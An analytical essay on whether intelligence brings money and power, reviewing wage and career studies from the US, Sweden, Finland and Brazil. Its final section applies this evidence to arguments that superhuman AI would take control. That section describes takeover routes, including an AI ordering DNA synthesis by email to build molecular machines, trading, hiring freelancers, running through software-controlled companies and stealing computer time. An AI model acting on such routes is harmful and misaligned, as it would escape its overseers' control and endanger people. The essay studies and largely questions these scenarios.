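These estimates use people's jobs to measure their skill, so a brilliant cashier counts as having average skill. Jobs with the same title may also be harder in large cities. A lawyer in New York might negotiate mergers while one in a small town mostly handles house sales, and the New York lawyer may also be more skilled.

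Bacolod and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the 1979 Survey, adding each worker's AFQT score relative to others in the same occupation. The reward for cognitive skill still rose with city size when they considered that skill alone. When they included people and motor skills, this increase was no longer statistically significant, but the increase for people skills remained significant. They attribute the difference to the smaller sample, which is plausible, but the evidence is still weaker for cognitive skill than for people skills.

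Test scores also vary more in large cities. The highest-scoring lawyers in very large cities score higher than those in small cities, and the lowest-scoring lawyers score lower. Ability may therefore explain more of the differences in pay in large cities, even if extra ability raises pay no more there than in small cities.

Edward Glaeser and Matthew Resseger (2010) found that workers produce more in larger American metropolitan areas if many residents are well educated, but that size makes almost no difference in poorly educated areas. This suggests that workers benefit from large cities by learning from the skilled people there. The finding is weak evidence about the return to ability, because skilled neighbours could raise the pay of clever and average workers by the same percentage.

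### When cities paid less-educated workers well

In *Work of the Past, Work of the Future* (2019), the economist David Autor reported that Americans without a college education used to earn much more in densely populated areas than in sparsely populated ones. By 2015 they had lost most of that advantage, although graduates still earned more in dense areas.

Autor's explanation is that big cities used to have many factory, clerical and administrative jobs that required specialised skills but no degree. Automation and imports eliminated most of these jobs, and people who would once have done them now more often do low-paid work, such as cleaning, for which wages are about the same everywhere.

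A fall in the city pay premium for people without degrees can make cities seem to reward education more, even if nothing has changed for graduates. If a degree raises pay by 40% in the countryside, and moving to the city raises everyone's pay by 30%, a degree is worth 40% in the city too. If the city premium for people without degrees then falls to 5%, while graduates' pay stays the same, a degree becomes worth about 73% in the city.

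It would be wrong, then, to treat today's difference between city and countryside as a permanent effect of complexity. New York in 1970 was already a huge and complicated place, with far more markets and organisations than any farming county, yet it gave less-educated people a large wage premium as well. (Autor compared levels of education, and the people without a college education changed too. As more of the able went to college, those who didn't were probably less able on average than in 1970.)

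Computers may have changed which cities benefit from new technology. In *Did the Computer Revolution Shift the Fortunes of U.S. Cities?*, Thor Berger and Carl Benedikt Frey of Oxford University tracked new occupations between 1970 and 2000 and classified cities by how much thinking their residents' jobs required (described in Morris, 2015, *How Computers Made Brainy Cities Rich*).

In the 1970s, cities with a lot of factory labour and repetitive work added the most new kinds of work, while cities with more cognitive jobs had less innovation and slower wage growth. From 1980 onwards, populations and wages grew faster in the cities with more cognitive jobs. San Francisco and Austin were among the five American cities where work was most cognitive in 1970, but this gave them no great advantage until employers adopted computers.

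These results complicate Nelson and Phelps's idea that quick learners gain when methods change. Methods were changing in the 1970s too, and the new work appeared mostly in cities with routine jobs. Quick learners may still have got ahead of their neighbours in those cities, but a study of whole cities wouldn't show this. The kind of technology also seems to matter, as well as the speed of change, because machines that need many workers to tend them create different opportunities from computers that replace filing clerks.

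### Why skill pays twice as much in the United States as in Sweden

The wage return to skills differs much more between countries at similar levels of development than between large and small cities. Hanushek, Schwerdt and colleagues (2015) found that wages were on average 18% higher per standard deviation of numeracy, with a range from 12% in Sweden to 28% in the United States. Eight countries, including all the Nordic ones, had returns between 12 and 15%, and six had returns above 21%.

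Sweden has large companies, advanced technology and a highly educated workforce, so its difference from the United States can't be explained by its being a simpler society. Hanushek and colleagues found lower returns where more workers belonged to unions, where the law made it harder to dismiss people, and where the government employed a larger share of the workforce.

The return to numeracy differs by 16 percentage points between Sweden and the United States, about five times the estimated difference between a large city and a small one. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the city estimates are for worker effects and job requirements. Still, institutions seem able to affect the return to ability at least as much as the size and complexity of the place where people work. Changes in how societies set pay could likewise explain some of what looks like the effect of modernity in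 a comparison across centuries.

*Coping with Change* (Hanushek and colleagues, 2017) extended the comparison to 32 countries and found higher returns to skill in those whose economies had recently grown faster. Nelson and Phelps's model predicts this pattern. Under that model, the faster learner in the earlier example would be about 3% ahead if the best methods improved by 1% a year, and 8% ahead if they improved by 4%.

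This is among the better evidence that change, and not just complexity, makes ability valuable, and it fits Castex and Dechter's explanation for the falling American return to ability after 2000. But 32 countries is a small sample, and fast-growing economies such as Singapore differ from slow-growing ones in many other ways. Growth can also come from building more factories of a familiar kind, which gives quick learners little advantage.

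The survey also tested people who were already working. An accountant who uses numbers every day may score higher than an equally talented bus driver who is out of practice. Part of the 18% could therefore come from good jobs improving skill, and this part might be larger in countries where jobs differ more in what they demand.

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, repeated its survey in 31 countries and economies in 2022 and 2023. Following the same countries between rounds would be a better test of whether growth raises the return to skill than comparing countries at one date, because laws and unions usually change slowly. If growth does raise it, the return should have fallen most where growth slowed most.

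### Ability in Brazilian and South African jobs

*Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (Germán Reyes, 2023) used a much larger set of test scores, from a college entrance exam that Brazilian students take over two days. It started from the records of 15 million students and linked them to later wages.

The exam lasts about ten hours, so a student's score depends partly on how well they cope with fatigue. Students receive the same questions in different random orders, which allowed Reyes to measure the effect of fatigue. Students were 7.1 percentage points less likely to answer a question correctly at the end of the day than at the beginning. He then estimated each student's endurance from how much their answers got worse, and treated the rest of the score as ability.

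Among students with the same endurance and similar backgrounds, those with one standard deviation more ability earned 15.4% higher wages early in their careers. One standard deviation more endurance went with 5.4% higher wages. Ordinary test scores reflect both, so if employers came to value endurance more, the return to intelligence could appear to rise in studies that don't separate the two.

The return to ability varied a lot between occupations and industries, and was generally higher in those that paid more. This fits Gottfredson's view that ability matters more in more complex jobs, if better-paid work in Brazil is also more complex. As an economy shifts towards such work, its average return to ability could rise even if the return within each job stayed the same. But the return could also be higher in well-paid industries simply because workers there negotiate their pay individually,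 while workers in low-paid industries get standard rates or the minimum wage.

Endurance paid especially well in jobs where a lapse of attention can do serious harm, such as operating a chemical plant or working in aviation. This is close to what Kremer's model predicts for tasks where one mistake can ruin everything. But Reyes could follow only people with formal jobs. Many Brazilians work informally, as street vendors or on small farms, and they are the people we would most like to compare with office workers.

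Nikolov and Jimi (2020), in *The Importance of Cognitive Domains and the Returns to Schooling*, compared city and countryside in South Africa more directly. Numeracy predicted earnings in an urban sample but not in a rural one, where memory and orientation (awareness of things like today's date) predicted them instead. This appears to match the results from Ghana, where higher test scores raised non-farm income but had no clear effect on farm income.

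However, people in the urban sample were 14 to 22 when the survey began in 2002, while everyone in the rural sample was at least 40. In older people, poor memory can be a sign of declining health, which would reduce earnings in a city too. As with the Ghanaian farms, the rural estimate may also be too noisy to reveal an effect of numeracy as large as the urban one.

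## Top earners, chief executives and politicians

A wage survey of a few thousand workers will include hardly any heads of large companies or members of parliament, so it can't show whether intelligence helps people reach those positions.

Swedish conscripts' test scores can be used to study top earners, chief executives and politicians because they cover about nine in ten young men, and researchers have linked them to wages, company registers and lists of election candidates. The men took the test before university or a career could affect their scores, and they had a reason to try because better results led to more rewarding military placements.

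The army reported cognitive ability on a nine-step scale. Each step except the top and bottom is half a standard deviation wide, and the middle step holds about a fifth of men. The top step starts 1.75 standard deviations above the average, or an IQ of about 126, and holds roughly the top 4%. The psychologists scored noncognitive ability on the same scale.

### Chief executives

Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer (2018), in *Are CEOs born leaders?*, matched these scores to the later careers of about 1.3 million men born between 1951 and 1978. About 26,000 of them ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010, and 148 ran a large one, with assets of more than 10 billion kronor (about 1.3 billion dollars). The table converts the average scores to standard deviations above the average man.

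| | Cognitive ability | Noncognitive ability | Average yearly pay, kronor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads of small companies | 0.45 | 0.60 | 752,000 |
| Heads of large companies | 1.04 | 1.30 | 6,219,000 |
| Doctors | 1.21 | 0.74 | 834,000 |
| Engineers | 1.02 | 0.46 | 572,000 |
| Lawyers | 0.78 | 0.60 | 761,000 |
| Finance professionals | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1,071,000 |

The heads of large companies score about 16 IQ points above the average man, but slightly below doctors, who earn far less and manage far fewer people. About one man in six scored higher on the cognitive test than the median head of a large company, while only one in a thousand earned more. These executives stand out more for noncognitive ability than for intelligence.

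Intelligence explains little of what the heads of large companies earn. They earn about 12 times as much as men outside the elite occupations, and they still earned almost 10 times as much after Adams and colleagues allowed for cognitive ability, noncognitive ability and height.

Many men had the same qualities and never led a large company. Adams and colleagues combined the three traits into one score, weighting each by how well it predicted becoming a chief executive. About 18,000 men in corporate management scored higher than the median head of a large company. About 74 of the 148 heads of large companies scored above that median, so roughly one in 240 of these managers ran a large company during the seven years. Some of the others may not have wanted to run a large company, but 3,610 of them were already running smaller ones. Luck, connections and experience probably decided many of the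 appointments.

### The odds for a man in the top step

Of the 148 heads of large companies, 16.9% had scored in the top step, compared with 4.2% of all men. To find how likely a top scorer was to lead a large company, we have to turn the first percentage around, using Bayes' rule:

chance of the position, given a top score = share of top scorers among holders × share of men who hold the position / share of top scorers among men

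This gives 0.169 × (148 / 1,268,176) / 0.042, or about one in 2,100. The same calculation works for the other steps.

| Step on the cognitive test | Share of all men | Heads of large companies | Chance of being one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 35.2% | 1 | 1 in 446,000 |
| 5 | 22.3% | 11 | 1 in 26,000 |
| 6 | 17.3% | 34 | 1 in 6,500 |
| 7 | 13.0% | 45 | 1 in 3,700 |
| 8 | 7.9% | 32 | 1 in 3,100 |
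| 9 | 4.2% | 25 | 1 in 2,100 |

A man in the top step was about 12 times as likely to lead a large company as a man in the middle step, and the chance roughly triples with each standard deviation. Researchers usually find that one standard deviation adds only 10 or 20% to wages. Yet more than 99.9% of the top scorers led no large company during the seven years counted, though their lifetime chances would be somewhat better. Intelligence therefore matters a great deal to who ends up in charge, but the chance is so small that an able young man could reasonably ignore it when choosing a career.

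Intelligence explains only part of the gradient, because men with high cognitive scores tend to do well in the interview too. In companies of all sizes, one more standard deviation of cognitive ability raised the chance of becoming chief executive by 0.55 percentage points, from an average of 1.1%. When Adams and colleagues compared men with the same noncognitive score and height, the increase was 0.31 points. The rise between the eighth and ninth steps could also be due to chance, because it depends on 57 men.

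### Politicians

*Who Becomes a Politician?* (2017), by Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, covers everyone who stood in Swedish municipal or national elections between 1982 and 2010, over 200,000 people. Cognitive scores, which are available only for men, rise with each rank. On a nine-point scale, the average man scores 5.1, unsuccessful municipal candidates 5.6, elected councillors 6.0, mayors 6.4 and members of parliament 6.7. Mayors score 0.68 standard deviations above the average man, or about 10 IQ points, and members of parliament 0.84, or about 13 points.

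Family background can explain only a minority of the gap in cognitive scores between elected politicians and the population, even if privileged families help their children into both good schools and politics. When Dal Bó and colleagues compared politicians with their own siblings, the gap was still 70% as large. The politicians' fathers also came from all parts of the income distribution, with only a slight tilt towards high incomes for mayors and members of parliament.

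In 2011, Swedish mayors had the same average cognitive score as heads of companies with 25 to 249 employees, but earned about 680,000 kronor a year, while the company heads earned about 1,050,000. Mayors have considerable power, since municipalities run schools, child care and care for the elderly, and employ a fifth of the country's workers. Wages therefore measure only part of what these mayors gained from their ability.

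These results may not apply to other democracies. In Sweden, parties rank the candidates, campaigns cost individuals almost nothing, and most councillors serve part-time alongside an ordinary job. Intelligence might matter less for becoming a politician in countries where candidates need to be rich or famous.

### Does ability stop rising near the top?

Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023), in *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, used the Swedish scores to measure how intelligent men were at each level of pay. They studied about 59,000 men, averaging each man's wages over 11 years around the age of 40. Average ability rose strongly with wages up to about 60,000 euros a year, then levelled off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them, although they earned twice as much as the next 2 to 3%,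 according to Wealth Professional's *There is an income level at which intelligence plateaus*.

Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reported a similar pattern for prestige. Among accountants, doctors, judges and members of parliament, for instance, people in the more prestigious occupations are not more intelligent than the others.

Intelligence can help people reach the highest incomes even if top earners are no more able, on average, than other well-paid people. Suppose that 1,000 men are very able and 9,000 are not. Of the very able, 200 reach good pay and another 20 reach top pay. Of the rest, 450 reach good pay and another 45 reach top pay. Very able men then make up 31% of both groups, so average ability doesn't rise between good pay and top pay. But 2% of the very able men reach top pay, compared with 0.5% of the others. Ability makes top pay four times as likely by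 getting men into the well-paid group, and something else determines which of them go further.

Differences between occupations could produce such a plateau. Adams and colleagues found that finance professionals earn nearly twice as much as engineers but are 0.4 standard deviations less able. If many men above 60,000 euros work in finance and many just below it are engineers, average ability could stay flat even though cleverer bankers earn more than other bankers. Adams and colleagues also split the top step of the ability scale into quarters, each about 1% of men, and found that chief executives' pay kept rising with ability at a nearly steady rate throughout.

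Fortune (2023) quotes Keuschnigg and colleagues as finding "no evidence" that men with extraordinary wages are more deserving than men who earn half as much. The data can't support such a broad conclusion. The researchers measured only cognitive skills, and only in men in Sweden, as the University of Amsterdam (2023) pointed out when it announced the study. Noncognitive skill could well separate the highest earners from the rest, since its return rose most among the best-paid Swedes. Wages also leave out capital income, so a founder who takes a small salary and owns a valuable company may look like a modest earner.

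The test's coarse scoring probably explains little of the plateau. The test can't distinguish a man with an IQ of 130 from one with an IQ of 150, so it could miss a few exceptionally able people among the highest earners. But the average score levels off far below the top of the scale. Suppose a fifth of the top earners have the top score, and these men are half a standard deviation more able than the top scorers in the pay group below. Measuring them exactly would raise the top earners' average by only a tenth of a standard deviation.

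### No plateau in Finland

Less than a month after the Swedish study appeared, the economist Marko Terviö drafted a reply using data on Finnish conscripts, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023). It follows men born between 1962 and 1974 and, like Keuschnigg and colleagues, averages their earnings from age 35 to 45. The two countries look almost identical for the bottom 90% of earners. Above that, average ability rises faster in Finland, whereas in Sweden it levels off. Finnish men at the 80th percentile of earnings have an average cognitive score at the 60th percentile, those at the 90th percentile of earnings are at the 68th, and those in the top 1% are at the 80th. Of that top 1%, 29% scored in the highest of the nine steps.

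Terviö repeated the analysis with a nearly continuous score and the curve kept the same shape, which is further evidence that the nine steps didn't create the Swedish plateau. In his wage data, the statistics office replaces each wage in the top 1% with the median of that group, so he can't compare the rich with the extremely rich. But the replacement should make the curve look flatter near the top, not steeper.

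Terviö calls the difference between the countries a mystery. Sweden and Finland may separate earnings from capital income differently, or future high earners in Sweden may have taken the test less seriously. Finnish conscripts take the test after starting military service, so it misses men who never served, about 20% of the total. But it covers more than 85% of the top tenth of earners, and the missing men would need very unusual scores to flatten the curve.

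Terviö also grouped men by ability instead of by earnings, which comes closer to measuring the return to ability. Average earnings rose across the whole range of ability scores, and somewhat faster among the highest scorers. His note is a preliminary draft, but it uses several times as many men as the Swedish study. Until someone explains the difference between the two results, the plateau is best treated as a finding about Swedish wages rather than about modern economies.

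### Very high ability

The Swedish and Finnish tests were designed for the whole population, so we can't learn much from them about the top 1 in 1,000. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began at Johns Hopkins University in 1971, used a harder test, the SAT. It has followed Americans who did exceptionally well on the SAT at about age 13, several years before college applicants take it.

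In 2005 Jonathan Wai, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow compared nearly 2,000 participants in the top 1% for their age. By their early thirties, those in the top quarter were more likely than those in the bottom quarter to have a doctorate, a patent, a high income or tenure at a leading university. Harrison Kell, Lubinski and Benbow reported in 2013 on 320 people who had scored in about the top 1 in 10,000. By age 38, 44% had doctorates, compared with about 2% of Americans.

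These gaps are evidence against a threshold, at an IQ of 120 for example, beyond which more ability makes no difference. But the participants came from families keen enough to enter a child for the test, and a very high score could itself lead to advanced courses and encouragement. Universities also award doctorates and tenure for intellectual work, so these outcomes may depend on ability more than wealth or political power does.

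In 2021, Matt Brown, Wai and Christopher Chabris looked for a threshold in ordinary populations, using four long-running British and American surveys of more than 48,000 people. They found no level of ability beyond which more ability stopped helping or did harm.

Wealth is a partial exception. Jay Zagorsky (2007) studied 7,403 Americans from the 1979 Survey and found that each additional IQ point was associated with $234 to $616 more income a year, or about $3,500 to $9,200 per standard deviation. But he found no clear relation between IQ and wealth once he held other factors constant. Able people may spend more of what they earn, and inheritance and luck with investments add a lot of noise. Zagorsky also adjusted for schooling, which removed any wealth that able people gained through more education. His result is good evidence that a clever person is not much richer than a less clever one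 with a similar education and background, but it doesn't rule out that clever people are richer overall.

### Do the returns follow a power law?

Zagorsky, the study of gifted youth and a 2016 paper on scientists don't support the claim that real-world impact follows a power law, with a tiny number of exceptionally intelligent people having enormous effects. A commenter cited them as evidence for it in an online discussion of the returns to intelligence.

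In Zagorsky's main estimate, income rises by a fixed number of dollars per IQ point, although the commenter credits him with finding an exponential rise. His result for wealth suggests the opposite of an exponential rise. Even an exponential rise can be modest. If each standard deviation of ability adds 10% to income, someone four standard deviations above the average earns only 46% more than the average person.

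Roberta Sinatra and colleagues found that some scientists publish more influential work than others throughout their careers. They estimated each scientist's quality from citations and did not test anyone's intelligence. A few scientists can receive most of the citations without being more intelligent than their colleagues, for example because they work in better laboratories.

In the study of gifted youth, people in the top 1 in 10,000 achieved more than the rest of the top 1%, but that result fits many curves, including a straight line. The shape of the curve also depends on the IQ scale, which test makers construct so that scores form a bell shape. A 15-point gap at the top need not represent the same difference in reasoning as a 15-point gap in the middle, so an "exponential" or "power law" pattern partly reflects how the scale is built.

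### Inherited positions

No reasoning test scores or comparable data exist for medieval lords, Roman senators or any other pre-industrial elite. The studies of Swedes, Finns and Americans can therefore show how much intelligence helps people reach the top today, but not whether it helps more than it used to.

Family companies give an indirect hint about pre-industrial societies, where people inherited many of the highest positions. Adams and colleagues found that Swedish men who ran a company their family had founded before them scored about 0.3 standard deviations above the average man in intelligence, compared with almost 0.6 for the heads of non-family companies. The gap was about 4 IQ points among companies of the same size, and about 2 points among companies of the same size and industry.

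This suggests that ability matters less where birth restricts who can compete, though the difference is small. The difference might have been larger under hereditary rule, because a kingdom that always passed to the eldest son had to accept him regardless of his ability. A Swedish family can pass over an unsuitable son or hire an outsider to run its company, and a badly run company may fail.

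## The argument from human societies to AI systems

Intelligence seems to bring people money and power, so some people expect AI systems to gain a great deal of both once they are more intelligent than we are. Written out, the argument has four premises:

- Modern institutions turn cognitive ability into resources at a high rate.
- AI systems will have more of that ability than people.
- Ability goes on paying at that rate, or a higher one, above the level of the cleverest people.
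- It also pays for machines, which aren't citizens, employees or owners.

It would follow that more capable AI systems gain disproportionate influence. Capability is how well an AI system performs across a wide range of tasks, and is the counterpart of cognitive ability in people. Grace's outline of the case for expecting AI to end in disaster includes a short version of this argument, in which AI slowly comes to control the future because its far greater intelligence makes power and resources easier to obtain.

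The argument depends on how well intelligence pays now, not on whether it pays more than it used to. It would be just as strong if intelligence had paid equally well in 1300. History could still matter if ability pays mainly while methods are changing. In that case, if AI makes methods change faster, the return to ability could rise just as very capable systems arrive.

### From Good to Bostrom

Early writers on the subject thought more about machines improving themselves than about markets and offices. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and could set off an "intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky (2013) argued in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that whether this happened would depend on the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much more ability an AI gains by using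 its existing ability to improve itself.

He illustrated this with a nuclear reactor, in which each neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons. If each neutron leads on average to *k* new ones, the reaction dies out when *k* is below 1 and grows when it is above 1. The first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was that slow only because the reaction depended on a few neutrons that emerged late. Without that delay, output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The speed of growth therefore depends on the delay between rounds as well as on *k*. An AI that improves by rewriting its own software could go through many rounds of improvement in the time it takes to build one chip factory.

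If *k* is below 1 for AI, each improvement makes the next one harder to find, and progress stalls. For example, suppose the gain is the base-10 logarithm of the work that goes into improving the system. A million units of work produce a gain of 6, and adding those 6 units to the original million raises the gain only to 6.000003. If *k* is slightly above 1, AI speeds up the growth of the whole economy, but no single system matters much. If *k* is far above 1, one system can get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky took this last possibility seriously because an AI could buy or steal more hardware, whereas people have never been able to spend the profits of farming or science on larger brains or faster neurons. The question is still open. Derek Thompson, a journalist who reviewed the debate in May 2026, described a camp of writers and technologists who expect AI that writes its own code to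 start a runaway cycle.

In this kind of return, ability produces more ability, so studies of wages provide little evidence about it. Human institutions matter only when the AI needs something done. In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI works out how to predict the structure of proteins, emails DNA sequences to online laboratories that make proteins to order, and uses the products to build molecular machines. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 later achieved the first of these steps, accurately predicting the shapes of most single proteins in 2020. But it was a specialised program that could do nothing else, and biologists were the ones who benefited.

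Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a much wider audience. Barak and Edelman's *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022) says that Bostrom distinguished minds that are faster than ours, groups of minds that achieve more together, and minds of better quality. He also listed skills that could give an AI great power, including hacking, technological research, economic productivity, long-range planning and manipulating people. An AI could use several of these skills only through human institutions. Economic productivity, for example, brings no income without customers.

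### How much power intelligence brings people

Grace doubts that intelligence brings people much power even now. She roughly estimates that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The upper figure matches Zagorsky's highest estimate, $616 per IQ point, multiplied by 30 points. For someone who would otherwise earn $50,000, the range is 12 to 37% more, or about 6 to 17% per standard deviation, in line with many of the American wage studies. Even a family that earns 37% more than its neighbours would not be expected to gain much power over them.

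She adds that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, isn't a major force in the world, and that elected politicians are only somewhat cleverer than average. She also notes that writers and comedians, who display their intelligence to an audience, become extremely rich and famous more often than scientists and engineers, who use theirs to make decisions. If intelligence were very useful for strategy, using it to make decisions should bring at least as much wealth and fame as displaying it. But she says this pattern may only reflect which fields happen to have a few huge winners, as in Rosen's analysis of superstars.

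Incomes also understate the link between intelligence and power, since most heads of large Swedish companies were well above average in intelligence, though hardly any of the most intelligent men led one. This suggests that if a few AI systems gain great influence, they will probably be very capable, but that high capability doesn't guarantee a system any influence.

### Above the human range

A common reply to such evidence is that people differ too little in intelligence for their wages to show what intelligence can do. If all humans fall within a narrow range of a much longer scale, a modest gain per standard deviation could add up to an enormous gain for a system far above that range.

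Grace answers with chess. The best and worst players differ by about 2,000 points on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The weaker of two players with that gap can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(2000/400)) ≈ 0.00001

points per game, the equivalent of one win in about 100,000 games. An amateur is perhaps 400 to 2,800 points better than someone who moves at random, so the human range is not small compared with everything below it. Computers also took decades to cross it, since they played at amateur level in the 1950s and beat the world champion only in 1997.

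The figure for random play comes from guesses on a chess forum. Practice also accounts for much of the gap between the best and worst players, so chess is good evidence of huge differences in skill but much weaker evidence of huge differences in general intelligence.

But even if the scale is long, the rate at which ability pays among people doesn't take a single system very far. Suppose that *b*, the return to ability, is 0.15. A system ten standard deviations above the average person would then earn about 4.5 times as much. To earn as much as a million average people, it would have to be

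ln(1,000,000) / 0.15 ≈ 92

standard deviations above average. Nobody knows what that would mean, since in a bell-shaped distribution only about one of the world's 8 billion people is more than 6.3 standard deviations above the average. For one system to gain great power through its height alone, ability would have to pay far more steeply above the human range than within it, and no study of people can tell us whether it does.

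A test score also indicates different abilities in people and in machines. A person who does well on a numeracy test can probably also follow a contract. Barak and Edelman point out that a $10 calculator does arithmetic better than any human but has no other skills. Modern language models are much broader than calculators and already beat most people on many tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the premise that AI will exceed human ability takes much less imagination now than it did in 2013. Their abilities are still uneven, though, and nobody can use the relationship between scores and earnings in people to predict earnings from a model's scores.

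Some sceptics argue that AI has little room to outperform humans at the tasks that bring power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple tools, at forecasting events such as elections. They think good human forecasters are already near the limit of accuracy, because chance causes most of the remaining error. They make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests.

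The AI Futures Project, a group that expects very rapid progress in AI, replied that there is surely a limit, but no reason for it to be at the human level. The most talented person in a village is usually less talented than the best in a city, who is less talented than the best in the world. If talent follows a bell curve, you would expect one person in a village of 100 to be more than 2.3 standard deviations above average, and one person in a city of a million to be more than 4.8 above. The top score depends on how many people there are, so the world's current best forecaster is not likely to be the best possible one. The group also points out that the best forecasting methods have improved several times since the 1980s.

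That is a good argument for expecting AI to exceed us, but it doesn't show that exceeding us is worth much. Grace gives the example of forks, which may already be 95% as good as they can be, so a brilliant designer could add at most about 5% to their value. In competitive work, such as trading or lawsuits, each side can always gain by being slightly better than the other. But if both sides use the same AI, the extra skill cancels out.

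Narayanan and Kapoor later denied, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), that they had set a permanent limit. Better data and tools improve human forecasters too, and some of those tools will be AI. They think the fair comparison is between AI and people who use AI, and they see no useful sense in which AI is the more intelligent of the two.

Chess gives a reason for caution about this comparison. Barak and Edelman note that in the 1990s and 2000s, a human working with a chess program could consistently beat the program alone. They know of no major tournament for such teams since AlphaZero appeared in 2017 and programs became much stronger, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess, attribute it to the machine's speed, and expect the same to happen in few other tasks. If they are wrong about management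 or investment, people who use AI will do best by following its advice, and the comparison they propose will no longer be a reason to expect humans to keep their influence.

### Long plans in an unpredictable world

Barak and Edelman, both computer scientists, accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, but argue that its advantage will be smallest in running companies and countries. They compare an AI engineer with an AI chief executive. The engineer can test a bridge or program before anyone relies on it, but the chief executive's strategy may take ten years to succeed or fail, and by then the plans of thousands of other people have interfered with it.

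Weather forecasting shows why more ability might help little with long-term plans. Suppose small errors in a forecast double every two days. A forecaster who measures today's weather ten times as accurately can forecast about 6.6 days further ahead with the same accuracy, because errors take that long to grow tenfold. Measuring it a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20 days. If business and politics are similar, even very large gains in ability let a planner predict only a little further ahead.

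They imagine two firms, one with AI engineers and a human chief executive who consults AI advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. They expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. They cite Swedish test scores in which doctors outscore politicians and most chief executives, and argue that leaders would come from the top one in a thousand if processing information quickly were the key to leadership. These scores are weaker evidence than they seem, because they partly reflect how each job selects people. Doctors have to pass difficult academic examinations and chief executives don't. A chief executive who reasons better might still run a company better.

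Gaining power doesn't always require seeing far ahead. A firm that makes slightly better decisions every month, and so grows 1% a month faster than its rivals, will be 3.3 times as large relative to them after ten years as it was at the start. The argument against long-range schemes is therefore a reason to doubt a sudden, cunning takeover, but much less of a reason to doubt a gradual one.

Some of Barak and Edelman's 2022 assumptions about AI are out of date. They noted that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, had worked mainly in games, and gave a reason to expect trouble elsewhere. If each step of a task has a 1% chance of ruining it, a system gets through 100 steps 37% of the time but through 1,000 steps only about 0.004% of the time, so it almost never receives the reward it needs to learn from. Developers have since used reinforcement learning to train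 language models on mathematics and programming, and they sell AI agents that work on a task for hours. Learning from rewards that come years later is still difficult, since nobody can repeat a decade of running a company a million times. But the longest tasks that AI does well are much longer than they were in 2022.

### Copies and speed

Grace thinks people confuse what one clever mind can do with what a society can do. A hundred thousand people on the Manhattan Project took several years to build an atomic bomb, even with the help of John von Neumann, perhaps the most gifted mathematician of his time. A machine somewhat cleverer than von Neumann might save a good deal of work on one project, but it wouldn't replace the other hundred thousand people.

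But once a developer has trained an AI system, anyone with the files and enough computers can run thousands of copies of it, each thinking faster than a person. Copying makes a much bigger difference than how far above average a single system's intelligence is. A million copies of an average worker would together earn as much as the single system 92 standard deviations above average, as long as their arrival didn't push wages down.

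Wages would probably fall, however. Able people earn more partly because they are scarce, and copying would end that scarcity. If any company could hire another von Neumann for the cost of electricity, the work of each one would sell for little more than that. The copies could transform science while the private return to their ability stayed low, just as useful inventions enriched a whole village without putting the inventor far ahead.

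Thinking faster shortens only the part of a project spent thinking. If thinking takes half the time and AI does it ten times as fast, the project takes 55% as long as before. Even instantaneous thinking would only cut that to 50%. Most of the Manhattan Project's workers were building and running huge plants to produce uranium and plutonium, and faster thinking wouldn't have sped up physical processes such as the setting of concrete. In hacking, trading and writing software, much less of the work has to wait for physical processes.

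Grace accepts that the amount of AI thinking could decide whether AI systems can take over the world. They can't if together they amount to slightly more than one von Neumann, and they probably can if they amount to a million human civilisations. The outcome depends on how much of that thinking serves the systems' own aims rather than the tasks people give them. A million copies that each do as they are told are a large workforce, but they have no more power of their own than one copy does.

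### Acting without legal standing

Able people can turn intelligence into resources partly because the law and other people let them sign contracts, own shares, vote, change jobs and go to court. An AI system may start without money, allies, social standing or evident trustworthiness. Grace lists these among the sources of power other than intelligence, and she sees no reason to expect intelligence to outweigh them all.

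AI systems that start with fewer resources than people could catch up if their resources grew faster, but closing a large gap takes time. If people start with a thousand times as much, and the AI systems' resources grow 5% a year faster, catching up takes about 142 years. If they grow 50% a year faster, it takes about 17 years. Both figures assume that people do nothing about it throughout.

Distrust is a further handicap. Suppose an AI manager produces 10% more than a human one but has a 2% chance each year of causing a disaster that destroys ten years' output. The expected annual loss is 20% of a year's output, so the owner does better with the human. Grace argues that this handicap would apply even to a perfectly loyal system if nobody could verify its loyalty.

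The case for expecting AI to overcome these obstacles is that many institutions now operate online. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the laboratory that receives the DNA sequences by email needn't know who sent them. A program can trade, rent computers and hire freelancers without meeting anyone in person. It may not even need a person to own the money. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that American law already allows people to set up a company controlled by software, with no human members, though other lawyers dispute this. An AI could also steal resources it can't buy, such as time on poorly protected computers.

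Corporations are not human beings, but they can already hold property and pursue goals for a very long time. Grace points out that much of the case for expecting disaster from AI would apply to corporations too. They seek power, their aims differ from most people's, and they do things far beyond any individual's ability, yet people have more or less kept them under control. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a corporation consists of people who can refuse, resign or talk to the police.

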